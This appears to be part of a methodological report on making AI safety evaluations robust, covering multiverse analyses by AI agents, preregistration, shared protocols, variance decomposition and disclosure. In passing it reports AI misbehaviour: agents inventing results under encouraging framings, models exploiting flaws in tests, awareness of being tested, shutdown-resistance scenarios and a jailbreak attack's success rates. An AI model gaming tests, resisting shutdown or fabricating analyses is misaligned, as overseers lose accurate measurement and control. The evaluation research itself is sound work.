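AI agents can now do most of the work of a multiverse analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed estimand. One came from a 2018 study in which 20 of 29 human teams found statistically significant evidence that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The other two covered programmers' speed with AI assistance, and Americans' television news habits and political views.

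The agents ran on four models and received one of five framings, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. A separate auditor, running on one of the same four models, checked each transcript and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or other clear faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Even among those, analyses of the political data differed on the sign of the effect.

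The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging framing than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most encouraging framing and 21% under the most sceptical, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. An auditor that reads one analysis at a time can catch a bad analysis, but it can't tell whether someone ran 20 sound analyses and kept the most convenient.

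Commissioning many independent analyses is now cheap. In a pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on stock-market data and revised their work twice, for a total of $1,558, or about $3.50 per run. If 30% of defensible analyses support a claim, someone who commissions ten independent analyses has a 97% chance of getting at least one that supports it, for about $35.

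Running more agents doesn't necessarily cover more of the defensible options. All 150 agents in the pilot estimated a trend by regression, though Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged this. In an earlier study, 58% of the human teams had used a method that no agent tried. On market efficiency, every agent running on Claude Opus chose one kind of measure, and 87% of those on Claude Sonnet chose another. Written reviews by other AI models left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but mostly because the agents copied the reports' choices.

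Gao and Xiao's main study therefore used four agents. One listed the choices behind a published result. A second rejected invalid options and picked the significance test before any estimates existed. A third ran the specifications, and a fourth reviewed the code. The study ran 1,755 specifications across ten papers from a management journal and cost $28 to $96 per paper (median $56).

The agents reproduced all ten original results. But the share of specifications that kept both the published sign and statistical significance ranged from zero to 78%, depending on the paper and outcome. Five papers contained a statement about robustness that their own data did not support. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so these figures don't show how common such problems are.

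When a second company's model repeated the whole process, it agreed with the first on the overall verdict for only six of the ten papers. For one paper, the share of supporting specifications was 10% in the first analysis and 46% in the second, because the second model never proposed a control for a trend that existed before the treatment. For another paper, the share was zero or 38%, depending on which significance test the model chose. The choice of specifications can therefore still change the result when a model makes it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models, which should reduce omissions but won't determine which test is right.

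The share of specifications that support a result can mislead even when the options look reasonable. In one paper, 91 specifications (about 47%) supported the published result, but 90 of them also found an "effect" on outcomes measured before the treatment, which the treatment can't have caused.

Cheap analysis by AI agents also helps people who check results. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams in the red-card study and let them choose whatever it left unspecified. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had little effect. An outside reviewer could do the same with the methods section of a safety evaluation, but would need the saved responses. If a developer publishes only a score, outsiders have little to check, and the developer can still use cheap agents to search for a favourable score.

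Both studies reanalysed fixed datasets, and neither tested safety evaluations. The closest equivalent in a safety evaluation is rescoring saved responses. Hullman warns that if nobody works out how to interpret the variation, automated multiverses could become "comprehensive tests of whether results align with questionable heuristics at scale".

### When to use it in a safety evaluation

The method works best for a narrow claim with one estimand, such as which of two models more often gives usable instructions when asked once. The choices left open should be equivalent, and most should be testable on saved responses. The evaluator should publish the list of choices before scoring and release the responses afterwards, so that a critic can add a missing specification. The evaluator should also report the results for each option, because a median can hide a split like the one in Zhang's data.

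The method is a poor choice when one option is known to be better. A developer with one carefully validated judge should report that judge's result, because adding 11 unvalidated ones would only make it less clear. The method also fails when every specification shares a fault, like the parsing bug that Gringras found. It works poorly on small test sets too, since 100 specifications applied to the same 40 requests mostly repeat the same sampling noise.

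Averaging over wordings needs particular care in scenario tests. In the shutdown experiments, one sentence about priorities changed which action counted as obedient, so an average over wordings with and without it has no clear meaning. Testing the different wordings is still worthwhile as an experiment on what causes resistance.

A multiverse analysis can also hide a real warning. If an agent attacks a real system under one realistic scenario and behaves well under 99 others, a report that 99% of specifications found no problem is accurate but draws attention away from the attack. The evaluator should report that case separately.

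## Other remedies and when to use them

Multiverse analysis suits a choice between equally good options. Four other remedies each solve a different problem. Evaluators can commit to one specification in advance, adopt a shared protocol, measure how much each choice adds to the spread of scores, or publish enough for others to redo the work.

### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. This stops them from choosing an analysis because they like its result. The network of government institutes that ran the joint tests in 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluation. Under this guidance, a team writes, reviews and approves its experiments,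 and even a draft report of the results, before it starts setting up the model for testing.

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI evaluators preregister, but it is probably a small minority. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 227 papers that compare AI systems using a language-model judge, and only 19.8% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Researchers who leave out such basic information are unlikely to have preregistered. One exception is Gringras's scaffolding study, which was preregistered.

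A preregistered choice can still be arbitrary. Suppose two evaluators preregister a comparison of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each using a different one of Zhang's 12 judge prompts. Even if both follow their plans, one might find GLM-5 less harmful by 1.8 percentage points and the other more harmful by 7.2 points. Preregistering the whole list of equivalent prompts, as in a multiverse analysis, avoids the arbitrary choice.

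Plans also rarely cover everything. Li and colleagues fixed SafetyRepro's settings and formula in advance, but after seeing the results they chose which pairs of models to highlight, which pass marks to use as examples, and which settings to drop as unusual. They disclose this, so readers can give those parts less weight.

A plan made before anyone has read a response may also contain a mistake, such as a token limit that cuts off every answer. The International Network recommends splitting the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for adjusting settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. For a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, that leaves about 100 for the final score. If 20% of the responses were harmful, the margin of error would be 8 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 400 requests were used. The Network calls the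 percentages a rule of thumb, and a safety evaluator who only needs to test the parser and the judge prompt could reasonably use 50 requests for that and keep 350 for the final score.

### Standard protocols

If two laboratories use the same requests, template, harness and judge, those choices can't explain a difference between their scores. Keeping a protocol standard takes work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When METR moved to new test software, it reported the change and retested models.

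A standard can also impose a bad choice on everyone. Any laboratory that had used RedSage-Bench's settings, which ignore everything after the first line break, would have given Qwen3.6 a score of zero. A shared harness may hide what a model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the session while keeping the important details. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. An evaluator who fixes a small budget can compare models fairly, but can't conclude that the models are incapable of a dangerous task.

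OpenAI recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest credible set-up for estimating what one model can do. It suggests its own coding tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness. The tool is open source, but it may still suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's. The International Network instead calls for identical scoring in every comparison, with prompts and settings also matched or not depending on the test's purpose.

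Safety researchers already have standard toolkits, including HarmBench, but many don't use them. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers find the toolkits inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and that academia gives little credit for maintaining them. Without a shared toolkit, implementation choices can change the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable versions of the chat template, token filter and number format, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

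The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI, is drafting voluntary guidance on benchmark tests, called AI 800-2. CAISI released the first draft in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network's July guidance links to the draft. In November, NIST also published a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. Comments close on 22 February 2027.

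The AI 800-2 draft mentions sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result depends on the settings. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft also warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis misses. The researchers had found that AI agents often coped with server failures but failed when someone reworded an instruction, and they asked NIST to go further and recommend that reports include how scores change under such variations.

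The International Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and how each change affected the results, but only suggests that they consider several judges or rubrics. An evaluator can follow this guidance and still publish one score from one specification. The guidance also excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. OpenAI's playbook covers safeguards but leaves misalignment for later. Evaluators who run shutdown tests like Palisade's therefore get little help from either document.

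### Splitting the variation in scores

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, measures how much each choice contributes to the spread of scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory assesses how well a score would hold under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. It therefore applies to the same equivalent choices as a multiverse. The researcher first estimates the variance from each source, then calculates how reliable the average score would be with more judges, prompts or test questions.

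For a comparison of models, the only variation that matters is variation that changes the gaps between them. A simplified formula for reliability is

M / (M + R/r + J/j + T/t + E/(r × j × t))

where r, j and t are the numbers of requests, judges and prompt templates, and the capital letters are variances:

- M: real differences between the models
- R: changes in the gaps between models from one request to another
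- J: changes in those gaps from one judge to another
- T: changes in those gaps from one template to another
- E: everything else, including randomness in the responses and verdicts

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum acceptable value. The part of the denominator after M is the error variance. The smallest gap between two models that a test can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

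In the following invented example, the models' true harmful rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the variance M is 36. The other variances are R = 400, J = 9, T = 12 and E = 400.

| Requests | Judges | Templates | Reliability | Smallest detectable gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 13.3 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 12.8 |
| 400 | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 11.2 |
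| 400 | 1 | 4 | 0.73 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 3 | 4 | 0.84 | 7.4 |

Using ten times as many requests barely improves reliability, because the judge and template terms, J and T, do not shrink when there is only one judge and one template. Even with unlimited requests, reliability would reach only 36/(36 + 9 + 12), or 0.63. Using three judges and four templates with the original 400 requests raises it to 0.84, but requires 1,600 responses and 4,800 verdicts per model.

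The formula ignores anything that raises or lowers every model's score equally. This is fine for ranking models but not for applying a pass/fail limit, because a strict judge can fail a model that a lenient one would pass. If judges' overall strictness has a variance of 25, the evaluator has to add 25/j to the denominator. This lowers reliability from 0.61 to 0.43 with one judge and one template, and from 0.84 to 0.70 with three judges and four templates.

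Anand applied the theory to about 350,000 judgments of chat answers. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on questions from several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, a single judge drawn from six current models could reach a reliability of 0.918 with unlimited questions. Adding three more judges to the pool, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, lowered that limit to 0.792. Whether Arena-Hard can meet the 0.8 standard with a single judge therefore depends on which judges count as acceptable. On MT-Bench, reaching 0.8 with 30 questions takes five judges from the smaller pool or 25 from the larger one.

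Improving the scoring method helped more than adding judges. When Anand replaced a generic 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the single-judge limit to 0.986, although that test covered only 11 systems. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind was smaller, at 7.0 points. Evaluators can remove most of this bias by showing each pair in both orders, but only 15.9% of the audited papers mentioned controlling for order.

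These figures describe the quality of chat answers and may not apply to harmfulness. Reliability also depends on which models are evaluated. Among ten leading models of similar quality, real differences made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. Anand prefers to report the smallest detectable gap because it doesn't depend on how different the models are. Mistakes that all the judges share raise reliability instead of lowering it.

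Hierarchical statistical models do the same job in a single calculation. For yes/no labels, the evaluator writes the log-odds of a harmful verdict as a sum of effects for the model, the request, the judge and the template, plus terms for combinations such as model and judge. The software treats the judges' effects as draws from one distribution and estimates its variance, which plays the same role as a variance in the formula above. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used hierarchical models to analyse 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, separating the sources of variation and estimating each question's difficulty. NIST, which published the work, reports that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

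Hierarchical models can also handle missing verdicts and designs in which some judges labelled more responses than others. They can't fix a design like Zhang's three-judge test, in which each judge had different prompts. With only three judges, any estimate of how much judges vary is very uncertain. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) usefully calculates reliability from a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a range for the coefficient instead of one value.

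### Disclosure

To rerun a result or score it differently, a reader needs:

- the exact test requests, and how the evaluator selected them
- the full prompt text, including templates and example answers
- the versions of the model and harness, the company that hosted the model, and all settings
- the judge's version and full instructions, and the code that reads its verdicts
- every threshold, including whether a score exactly at the threshold counts, and the rules for refusals and unreadable answers
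- every raw response and verdict

OpenAI asks third-party evaluators to report the claim, the content of the test, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for problems such as cheating or awareness of the test. These checks can change a result greatly. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

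OpenAI's list omits the judge's instructions and the thresholds, although OpenAI separately asks for the scoring method when evaluators compare systems. The International Network covers much of what is missing by asking evaluators to keep the judge's logs and the scoring settings. Li and colleagues offer a disclosure template, the GRID card, for researchers who publish benchmark results. Any template for safety tests should cover the choices that changed scores in their study, such as the prompt template, the number of example answers and the scoring path.

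Current practice falls well short of this. In Anand's audit, 91.2% of papers named the judge model, but only 38.8% gave its exact version. Stored records can also expose faults that a description of the method would miss. In Anand's own study, the service that passed requests to the judges returned a saved copy of the first verdict for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges initially appeared perfectly consistent when they scored the same answer again. Anand found the fault because the logs included an identifier for each response.

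Disclosure can't stop a developer from trying 20 specifications and describing only the best one in detail. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the test if the company has changed or withdrawn the model, though they can still rescore saved responses. Some of those responses contain dangerous instructions, and OpenAI allows evaluators to withhold details for security or confidentiality. A reasonable compromise is to publish the verdicts and give the full responses only to vetted reviewers.

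### Which remedy to use

| Problem | Remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | Preregister the equivalent options, run them all and report each result | Errors that all the options share |
| Inaccurate judge | Compare the judge with human labels for each model, then correct the rate or replace the judge | Uncertainty in the judge's error rates |
| Disputed construct | Write down each definition and report a separate result for each | Which definition should decide |
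| Noise | Split the variation by source, then add requests, runs, judges or templates where it is largest | Bias, which more data won't remove |
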